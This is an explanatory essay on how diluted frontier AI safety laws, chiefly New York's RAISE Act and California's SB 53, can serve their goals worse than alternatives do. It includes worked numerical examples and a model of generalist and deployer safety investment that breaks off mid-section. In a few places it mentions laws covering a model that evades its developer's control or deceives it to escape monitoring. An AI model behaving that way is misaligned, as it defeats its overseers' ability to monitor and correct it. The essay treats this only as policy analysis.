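# How weakened AI safety laws can backfire

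## What does it mean for a weakened safety law to backfire?

AI safety laws require the companies building the most capable AI models to guard against catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Legislators in the United States and Europe have proposed many of these laws, but few have passed in the form their sponsors wanted. Some supporters of such laws regard a weakened version as a useful start. Others fear that it can leave the public less safe than no law would, or than a better law that might have passed later.

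New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a clear case of weakening. Both houses of the state legislature passed it in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a model (using it or making it available to others) if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The state attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and seek fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

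Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. The rewrite, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the earlier text. It does not ban deploying dangerous models. A large developer must publish and follow a document describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million.

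Dilution, or watering down, means weakening a proposal during negotiation by cutting its duties, scope, enforcement or duration. The RAISE Act was diluted twice. As introduced in March 2025, the Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* also required a yearly independent audit and protected employees who reported dangers. It capped fines for a first violation at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its models, and fines for later violations at 15%. Before the bill reached the governor, legislators dropped the audit and the employee protections and replaced the percentages with fixed sums. The fixed sums matched the old maximums for a developer that had spent $200 million, but for one that had spent $2 billion, they cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $100 million to $10 million.

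| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a dangerous model | Ban | Ban | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Employee protections | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum fine (first, repeat) | 5%, 15% of computing cost | $10m, $30m | $1m, $3m |
| Main test of size | Over $100m spent on computing | Over $100m spent on computing | Over $500m annual revenue |
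| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Dedicated oversight office | None | None | Yes, with power to make rules |

The last two rows show changes in the opposite direction, which is common. A bill can lose most of its force in negotiation and still gain a useful provision.

A law backfires when it serves its own goal worse than a stated alternative would have. A law that does little good has not necessarily backfired. A $1 million fine may hardly trouble a company with billions in revenue, but it deters at least as much as no fine. Harm to some other goal does not count either. The essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* lists slower technological progress among the downsides of weak rules, but that would be a backfire only if the slowdown made AI more dangerous.

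### Three baselines

The baseline for judging a weakened law can be no law, the laws already in force, or a stronger law that might pass later. People who argue about a weakened bill often have different baselines in mind.

The amended RAISE Act is better than no law, because it creates duties that a court can enforce. It adds less to existing laws, because California's SB 53, a similar statute, took effect a year before New York's will. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California gives 15 days, and New York's regulator can add reporting requirements. The New York act's duties also apply in addition to those under other laws, so it doesn't weaken them. It is much harder to say whether the act is worse than a stronger law passed later, since nobody knows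 what New York would have passed if the sponsors had refused the governor's terms.

A weak safety law can be better than no law but worse than waiting for a stronger one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a weak law would prevent 2 units of harm a year and a strong law would prevent 10. Over ten years, the weak law alone would prevent 20 units. Now suppose that if the legislature passes nothing today, the strong law has a 50% chance of passing in two years. The strong law would prevent 80 units over the remaining eight years, so waiting prevents 40 on average. Passing the weak law now prevents 20 units, plus another 64 if the strong law replaces it after two years. If the chance of replacement stays at 50%, passing the weak law prevents 52 units on average and is the better choice. If passing it cuts that chance to 10%, the average is only 26.4 units, and the weak law has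 backfired. The two options are equal when the chance is about 31%.

The dispute depends largely on guesses about how likely the strong law was in the first place and how much the weak one changes that likelihood. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), the legal scholar Salib defended the RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it, arguing that rejecting a bill makes sense only for someone who can describe a better one and has reason to expect that it will be on offer. Salib saw no such prospect in Congress and thought that waiting even four years was reckless given how fast AI was improving.

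The pace of AI can also support the opposite priority. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* welcomes weak rules but argues for putting limited effort into strong ones, partly because weak rules are unlikely to prevent the worst outcomes and time may be short. The essay adds that publicly backing the RAISE Act took nothing away from strong rules, because the act was not competing with a stronger bill. That seems right for endorsers but less clearly so for the sponsors, who had a stronger bill and had to decide how much of it to give up.

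Critics can also judge a single bill against two baselines at once. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, by the journalist Hashim (2026), criticizes a leaked draft of a federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that it could forestall stronger regulation in the future. A lawyer could check the first claim by comparing the draft with current statutes, but the second is a forecast that can't be settled by reading the text.

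### Why negotiation weakens bills

Several people or bodies can each stop a bill. Political scientists call them veto players, and in an American state they include both legislative chambers and the governor. A version of the bill can pass only if every veto player prefers it to no bill, so adding a veto player can shrink the set of versions that can pass but never enlarge it. A sponsor who badly wants some law will also find it hard to refuse a version that contains little of what they sought.

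New York's governor gets some bargaining power from a practice called chapter amendments, in which the governor agrees to sign a bill instead of vetoing it only if lawmakers promptly amend it as requested (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul's opening proposal for the RAISE Act copied SB 53 almost word for word, and she at first treated it as her best offer. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, a requirement to describe safety measures in detail, and the new oversight office, but failed to recover the ban on releasing unsafe models. Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, still counted the outcome as proof that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

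The companies that a safety law would bind are few, rich and well informed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that much the same firms had given their views on all of them, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. It attributes this to the industry's concentration. The law would protect the general public, but each person has only a small stake in preventing a disaster that may never come, and hardly anyone will read a bill's definitions section. Berman and Oberfield report that technology companies pressed their views aggressively on the RAISE Act and persuaded the governor to soften it.

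Not every cut is a concession to industry, though. Hochul's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and vague duties are hard to comply with. CSIS also found a fault in a clause that extended the RAISE Act to models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). Developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models, which the clause would not have covered. But lawmakers removed the clause without replacing it, so the amended act leaves out small distilled models as well.

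Negotiators tend to make similar cuts from one bill to the next. They replace duties to act with duties to disclose. In CSIS's comparison, the newer state bills no longer require a built-in full shutdown, and there is no consensus on requirements to hold back a dangerous model. Negotiators also narrow the scope. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed obligations on the operators of large computing clusters, while the RAISE Act covers only developers. Changes to thresholds can look technical but matter a good deal. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* pointed out that a revenue test exempts developers that have built powerful models but don't yet earn much. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing a person familiar with the talks, reported that the governor's proposal also dropped requirements for future models from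 foreign developers such as DeepSeek.

Lower fines weaken enforcement, as does taking away a regulator's power to seek a court order. Expiry dates and late starts shorten the time a law is in force. The RAISE Act as passed would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after becoming law, but the amended act takes effect in January 2027. Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 and then delayed its provisions until at least June 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*.

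Where the technology changes quickly, the most important loss may be the power to update the law, which is easy to overlook. The European Union's AI Office can bring a model under the strictest duties even if it falls below the usual computing threshold. A draft of SB 53 included a much weaker version of this power, but the final law left it out. New York's act makes some provision for updates. Its new office can require additional reports and, from 2028, must recommend changes to the act each year if it sees a need for them.

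### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that half of an ideal set of rules is not necessarily better than none. Suppose an economy would work best if several conditions all held, but one of them cannot be met. Meeting all the others is then generally no longer the best policy, and meeting one more of them can make things worse. The parts of an economy affect one another, so a change that would help if everything else were in order may worsen a problem elsewhere.

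Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, illustrates the theorem with tariffs. A small country produces good X, imports goods Y and Z, and has a tariff on Z that it cannot change. Free trade in both imports would be ideal, but with the tariff on Z fixed, the best tariff on Y depends on how people use Y. If Y can substitute for both X and Z, the best tariff on Y lies between zero and the tariff on Z, because with no tariff, Y would draw buyers away from Z, which they already buy too little of. If people use Y together with Z, the country does best to subsidize Y. If they use Y together with X, it should tax Y more heavily than Z.

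The theorem gives no reason to presume that partial measures do harm. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, calculated an example with three equally important goods, one of which has a fixed 10% tax. Abolishing a tax on another of the goods lowers welfare if that tax is below 9.6% and raises welfare if it is above 9.6%. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had argued in 1977 that policymakers who know little about these interactions should apply the ideal rule wherever they can. Lipsey replied that Ng's own assumptions supported leaving things as they were, and that more realistic assumptions gave no general reason to favor any policy, including the status quo. He recommended looking for improvements case by case, using theory, evidence and a good deal of judgment.

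The theorem concerns economic efficiency, so applying it to safety law is an analogy. In a small example of the same logic, activity A does 4 units of harm per user and activity B does 10. Each has 50 users, so total harm is 200 plus 500, or 700. A legislature wants to restrict both but manages to restrict only A. Ten users stay with A, 30 move to B and 10 quit both.

| | Users of A | Users of B | Total harm |
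|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50 | 50 | 700 |
| Restrict only A | 10 | 80 | 840 |
| Restrict only B | 80 | 10 | 420 |

Harm rises by 140 units to 840, although fewer people take part in the two activities combined. The thirty people who move to B add 6 units each, or 180 in total, while the ten who quit remove 4 each, or 40 in total.

In the bottom row, the legislature restricts only B and users respond in the same proportions, with 30 moving to A and 10 quitting. That law is just as partial, but it cuts harm by 40%. Even restricting A would have reduced harm if fewer people had switched. If a share *s* of those who leave A go to B, harm changes by 10*s* − 4 units for each person who leaves, so it increases only when *s* is above 0.4. In the example, *s* is 0.75. In several other regulated fields, researchers have measured how many people or firms switch.

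### The legal tools

Laws can try to prevent harm or respond to it afterward. LawAI classes licensing and pre-release testing as preventive, and incident reporting as responsive. Prevention matters more where harm is fast or irreversible, but it requires lawmakers to predict what will go wrong, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses.

The most common tool in frontier AI law is the safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The amended RAISE Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the developer's internal use of its models. The developer decides what level of danger triggers action and what that action will be. The attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the document some legal force. But the risk of a fine also gives the developer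 a reason to promise little, and *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* raises the possibility that companies will publish toothless frameworks as a result.

Incident reports let regulators know when something has gone wrong. Their value depends on the deadline and on what counts as an incident, and lawmakers can narrow the definition without changing the deadline. The RAISE Act as passed required developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves, which a thief could use to run it) within 72 hours if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline but requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

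In an independent evaluation, an outside body checks a developer's models, its safety practices or its compliance with the law. Under the original RAISE bill, an auditor would have seen unredacted documents and written a report to be published with redactions. The amended act requires a large developer only to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model. Illinois has made outside evaluation mandatory in SB 315. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for it, but allows exceptions if a model is similar to one already considered safe or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

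Liability makes a company pay for harm that it causes, which compensates victims and gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand. Neither the passed nor the amended RAISE Act lets private individuals sue over a violation, but both leave other laws in place, so an injured person can still bring whatever claims those laws allow. Such claims can be slow and expensive, as LawAI notes, and victims bear the loss in the meantime.

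Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids them from going further. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. As a floor, it would introduce reporting in states that don't require it and leave New York's 72-hour rule in place. As a ceiling, it would do the same for those states but cancel New York's rule, so it could be better than having no law and still backfire compared with the laws already in force.

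In 2025 Congress considered, and eventually dropped, a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Salib warned at the time that the ban would leave the country with no law aimed at large-scale AI disasters, since Congress seemed unlikely to pass one. A year later, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, but also to give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care") and to let the federal government block unsafe models.

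## What gets lost between a safety proposal and the law?

The parts of a safety law depend on one another. A frontier AI bill typically requires a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, let someone check its compliance, and pay a fine if it fails to comply. A fine deters only if somebody is likely to discover the breach, and a checker can discover a breach only if the developer has made specific commitments in the framework. So when negotiators cut one part, they change what the remaining parts do, even if the wording of those parts stays the same.

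Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer would save $2 million by skipping a safety test it promised in its framework. A yearly audit gives the state a 50% chance of finding out, and the fine is $10 million. The expected fine is $5 million, so the developer runs the test. If legislators drop the audit and the chance of discovery falls to 10%, the expected fine is $1 million, and skipping the test saves money. If they keep the audit but cut the fine to $1 million, the expected fine is $500,000, and skipping the test still saves money. If they make both changes, the expected fine is $100,000, 2% of the original. California's legislators dropped the audit and cut the fine in the last weeks before they passed SB 53.

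### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. The provisions of the first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), reinforced one another. The bill applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol with objective requirements, detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The developer also had to record its tests so that third parties could repeat them, and hire an auditor every year and give them access to unredacted documents. A senior executive had to sign a yearly statement that assessed, among other things, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. In court, a judge could consider whether the protocol was worse than those of comparable developers,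 so a vague protocol could have counted against its developer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for SB 53. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, also covers only the largest models, and it reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes its coverage narrower than that of the bill he had criticized for leaving out smaller models.

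According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, SB 53 left out SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm from the outset and focused on transparency. The bill was weakened further between late August and early September 2025.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Ban | No ban | No ban |
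| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Reporting stolen model weights | If the theft raises the risk of critical harm | If the theft could create a safety risk | Only if the theft causes death or injury |
| Who can update the law's scope | State agency | Attorney general | Legislature only |
| Who can safely report a catastrophic danger | Employees, contractors, advisers, officers | Employees, contractors, officers | Employees in safety roles |
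| Revenue test for the main duties | None | $100m | $500m |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $10m | $1m |

The last row makes SB 53 look weaker than it is in one respect. SB 1047's percentages applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets the attorney general seek a fine for a missing document or a broken promise, even if nobody has been hurt. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But its fines apply only to large developers. Developers below the revenue line must also report serious incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

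It is hard to tell who asked for each change. The Assembly committee's analysis lists more than a dozen changes and says legislators made them to address opponents' concerns. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener spoke with TechNet, a trade group. When asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer these questions".

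At least one change went against what the main trade groups wanted. In a joint letter, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another industry association argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. Newsom's experts had warned against tests based on company size for the same reason, but legislators raised the revenue test fivefold. The groups also asked that companies get 60 days to correct violations before facing a fine, but legislators did not grant this.

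Nearly all of these cuts made SB 53 less useful without leaving California worse off than it would have been with no law. The state had no audits of frontier developers and no ban on releasing dangerous models before the act, so it lost neither. The exception is a clause added late in the negotiations that stops cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Without SB 53, San Francisco could have tried to write such rules for the AI companies within its borders. This loss is probably small, since few cities could afford the staff to assess a frontier model.

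### Simplified conditions and fixed thresholds

Negotiators often replace a condition that requires judgment with one that is easier to apply. The July draft of SB 53 required a report if a theft of model weights could create a safety risk. On September 5, legislators limited the duty to thefts that result in death or bodily injury. The new condition is clearer because a company can more easily establish that someone has died than estimate an increase in risk. But the report now comes too late to prevent the first injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards.

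The state would have received no such reports without SB 53, so this too is a smaller benefit. The act does require one kind of early warning. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Computing thresholds are easy to state, but they go out of date. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated them every year by regulation. SB 53 only directs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes, starting by January 1, 2027, and leaves it to the Legislature to enact them. The Assembly committee noted that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a catastrophically dangerous model. If so, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss more of the dangerous models each year. Legislators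 can lower it, but amending the act gives its opponents another chance to bargain over its terms.

Outsiders also struggle to tell which companies a computing threshold covers, because developers do not always disclose how much computing power they used. The San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies subject to SB 53: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that, as of January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. Of those two, only OpenAI was publicly known to have also passed the revenue test.

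### The late changes to whistleblower protection

Once legislators removed the audit, employees became the main check on whether a company was following its own framework, because few other people are in a position to know. Yet legislators cut back protection for those employees in the same round of amendments. Between September 2 and 5, 2025, they replaced dozens of lines on whistleblowers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. In the final act, the special protection for reporting a catastrophic danger covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

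Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, another co-sponsor, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider how they might be harmed if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. Gandhi thought protecting too many people would invite unfair use of the law. Some early supporters disagreed. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, said the narrower definition threatened accountability, and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy was disappointed that the act covered only certain jobs and certain threats.

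The cut was serious, but smaller than some critics suggest. SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to wait for a disaster or prove that one is coming. A comparison published by the San Francisco Public Press incorrectly marks the act as offering no protection before harm occurs.

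California's general whistleblower law also still protects every employee who reports illegal conduct. SB 53 made that law more useful, because a false statement about a safety framework, or a failure to follow one, can now be a violation that any employee may report to the authorities. LawAI considers this SB 53's main achievement for whistleblowers.

The remaining gaps are wide. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that an employee who feared 49 deaths would not be covered, whereas New York law protects a warning of significant harm to one person. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with $500 million in revenue,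 although a dismissed employee can also sue.

Even the meaning of "covered employee" is uncertain, partly because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in two ways. A theft of model weights counts for company reports only if it causes death or injury, but for whistleblowers it also counts if it causes loss of property. LawAI suggests that under the second definition, anyone who works on information security might be responsible for addressing the risk of such an incident, and so be covered. Under a narrow reading, the law might protect only members of the safety team. A court may have to decide, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that the act's many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive.

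SB 53 gave whistleblowers more protection than earlier California law and took none away. It could still hurt people who overestimate that protection. A contractor who had read about the law might report a danger, lose the contract and then discover that the law offered no remedy. Neither LawAI nor the San Francisco Public Press reports such a case.

### Compliance on paper

SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject its framework must cover, and sets no minimum level of detail. A company can therefore comply by writing a little about each subject.

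Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks this has already happened. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he wrote that xAI meets the California act's requirements with a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in "cursory and general terms". xAI's founder, Elon Musk, often speaks publicly about the existential risk from superintelligence. Bullock saw no realistic way for California to make xAI match the detail its competitors typically provide.

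SB 1047 would have guarded against safety frameworks that promise very little by requiring that outsiders be able to check compliance, having an auditor review each framework, and letting a court compare it with those of other developers. Under SB 53, a company can avoid most of the penalty by promising less in its framework, because it then has fewer commitments to break.

The xAI example shows SB 53 failing at one of its stated purposes, because the act made reporting mandatory but did not standardize it. The Legislature found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that some were not reporting enough, and it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

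The example does not show that the act made anyone less safe. The act would do that only if it led other developers to cut their frameworks down to xAI's level, or led the public to mistake a thin document for evidence of safety. About six months after the act took effect, Bullock still described the competitors' frameworks as meeting the industry standard. Whether the public is being misled is harder to measure, but the Assembly committee warned that published reports on AI models vary so much in detail that readers may wrongly conclude that some models are safer than others. Bullock considers SB 53's light touch good on the whole, with empty compliance as one of its drawbacks.

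### The penalty for false statements

One clause of SB 53 might do harm. It forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, whether in official documents or in interviews, podcasts and blog posts. Critics argue that this makes silence the safest choice for a company, because an executive who speaks frankly about a danger may get something wrong and expose the company to a fine. The public would then hear less about AI risk from the people who know most about it.

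But SB 53 does not let a large developer stay silent. The developer must publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Because these disclosures are mandatory, a penalty for lying makes them more reliable. Here too, one part of the law depends on another. If a legislature adopted the penalty without the disclosure duties, a company could avoid the penalty entirely by saying nothing.

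The critics can answer that interviews are voluntary, so the incentive to keep quiet in them remains whatever else the act requires. The xAI example strengthens their point, because a company that can meet its duty with a cursory document doesn't have to say much. How well the reply to the critics works therefore depends on how much detail the state can demand, and California can demand little.

Several features of the clause limit the damage. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exception when they narrowed the bill late in the process, and it improved the law by protecting executives who are honest but mistaken. Only the attorney general can seek the fine, which is at most $1 million, and only from a large developer. The clause probably doesn't cover forecasts about AI in general, because it concerns risk from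 the developer's own models.

There is little evidence either way on whether companies have become more guarded. If the critics are right, executives should be cautious in interviews, and if the reply to them is also right, company documents should be informative. Bullock describes the opposite at xAI, where founder Elon Musk talks freely about extinction and the framework has hardly any content. This is only one company, and Musk may be unusually willing to take legal risks, but the example suggests that thin disclosure is a more pressing problem than executives being afraid to speak.

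### New York's RAISE Act

New York's negotiations began with Governor Hochul's proposal to adopt the text of SB 53, the law that California's negotiations had produced. She reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The resulting act still avoids some of SB 53's weaknesses.

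Small differences in the laws' wording may matter a great deal. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that California's developers must describe how they "approach" various risks, while New York's must describe in detail how they "handle" them. A developer could say that its approach to a risk is to monitor the situation, but it would have more trouble presenting that as a detailed account of how it handles the risk. New York's new oversight office can also respond to an empty framework by making rules. Bullock doubts how far it can go, since practical and constitutional limits may prevent a New York financial regulator from closely supervising software companies in California.

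The rewrite brought other gains. Cooley lists new duties to publish a report with each new frontier model and to regularly send the regulator summaries of the risks from internal use. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Large developers must register with the state and help pay for the office. A developer that fails to file its registration statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

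Copying and editing another state's text can also garble it. Under California's law, a catastrophic risk can arise from a model that evades its developer's control. New York's version, as Wiley quotes it, adds that the evasion must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This makes the definition circular, and a court may have to work out what it means.

The effect of cutting whistleblower protections from an AI bill depends on what other laws provide. New York's final RAISE Act has no employee protections of its own, but the state's general labor law already protects contractors and covers warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw may well be safer reporting it in New York than in California, whose AI act includes only narrowed whistleblower protections.

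New York is preparing for the RAISE Act to take effect in January 2027. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, and Governor Hochul said that month that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirement for a shutdown mechanism, so an active regulator might restore part of what negotiators removed. In November, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, and the oversight office opened registration for developers (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

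New York's losses are also missed benefits when compared with having no law. The state had no ban on releasing dangerous models before the RAISE Act and still has none.

### The European Union's code and its delays

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets general duties for developers of large models and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show some other way that it complies. Weakening the code does less damage than weakening SB 53, because companies still have a legal duty under the Act.

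The drafters narrowed the code. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks for developers to address. The final version requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. On these risks, it is stricter than California's act in several ways. A signatory must report a theft of model weights within five days, even if no one has been hurt. It must also send its full framework and its report on each model to the EU's AI Office. But the public may see less than in California, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

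The EU also kept more room to adapt. The AI Act's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. As the Assembly committee describes, regulators can also consider other criteria, such as a model's capabilities and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models below the threshold. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act lets the Commission impose these fines from August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

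In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that concerns a different part of the AI Act, the rules on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. The Commission proposed to delay the rules until the standards were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

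The delay is another example of one part of a law depending on another. A duty to meet a standard cannot work well before the standard exists, so the Commission had a practical reason to postpone the duty. But the public would lose up to 16 months of protection in the first case. Companies that had prepared on time would also have spent money earlier than necessary, while those that had waited would benefit. That could make firms slower to prepare for the next deadline, though this effect would be hard to separate from ordinary lateness.

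### The case for SB 53

Supporters of SB 53 can point out that its stronger predecessor, SB 1047, never became law. Newsom vetoed it after it passed both houses of the Legislature, so Wiener had good reason to write a bill that Newsom would sign. SB 53 passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. It has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois and New York have since enacted laws that build on it.

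The narrower bill also met much less resistance. The San Francisco Public Press reported that opponents of SB 1047 included 165 companies and organizations. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists only nine groups that opposed it or wanted further amendments, although several were trade associations that speak for many companies. Anthropic supported SB 53 and, in a letter quoted by the committee, contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

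Anthropic also made an argument that does not depend on politics. Several developers already published safety frameworks, but without a law, competition might tempt them to cut back. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to gain an advantage by dropping its framework. If that is right, the act can be valuable because it stops leading companies from doing less, even though it required little beyond what they already did. The xAI example limits this argument, since a company could keep publishing a framework while gradually removing its content.

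Woodside defended the bill as a way to generate evidence. Nobody yet knows which harms from AI will matter most, and reports from developers could show legislators where stricter rules are needed. The state's first yearly summary of serious incidents is due in January 2027. Its usefulness will depend on the definitions that legislators narrowed. Under those definitions, the mandatory reports would leave out any theft of model weights that caused no injuries.

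These arguments justify the move from SB 1047 to SB 53 better than they justify the cuts made to SB 53 in September. The July version, with audits from 2030 and a $10 million fine, had already dropped the release ban and the liability that made SB 1047 so contentious, and it had passed the Assembly committee by 10 votes to 0. That vote does not prove that Newsom would have signed the July version, but the public record does not show that he insisted on removing the audit or on protecting fewer whistleblowers. Some of the September cuts may have been necessary to get his signature, but others may have made no difference.

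## How can a weak safety rule make AI less safe than no rule?

Negotiators who weakened SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly gave up protections that the public had never had. A weak rule can make AI less safe than no rule if it leads a company to do less safety work than it otherwise would. This could happen because one company often trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it for use in a hospital or a law firm. If the law holds only the second company responsible for the finished product, the first may leave more of the safety work to the second.

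In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used a mathematical model to prove that a weak safety rule can make AI less safe. In their model, if a regulator sets a minimum safety level only for the adapting company, and sets it slightly below what the market would have delivered without a rule, the finished product becomes less safe than it would have been. The proof is about simplified companies, so its value for policy depends on how closely real companies resemble them.

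### The model

The model has two companies: G, the generalist that develops a general-purpose AI model, and D, the domain specialist that adapts it. Laws often call a company in D's position a deployer. In the simplest version, the companies choose only how much to invest in safety. G moves first and raises the technology's safety from zero to β₀. D sees this level and then sets the product's final safety level, β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀.

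Customers pay more for a safer product. Revenue is rβ₁, where r is the revenue from each unit of safety. G receives a share δ of it, a number between 0 and 1, and D receives the rest, 1 − δ. Each company pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of its contribution, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The numbers c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive the work is for G and for D. The companies' earnings (economists call them utilities) are:

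- G earns δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- D earns (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Before either company moves, the regulator announces a minimum θG for G's level β₀ and a minimum θD for the final level β₁. With no rule, both minimums are zero. Penalties are so severe that neither company breaks a rule, but either can pull out, and then both earn nothing.

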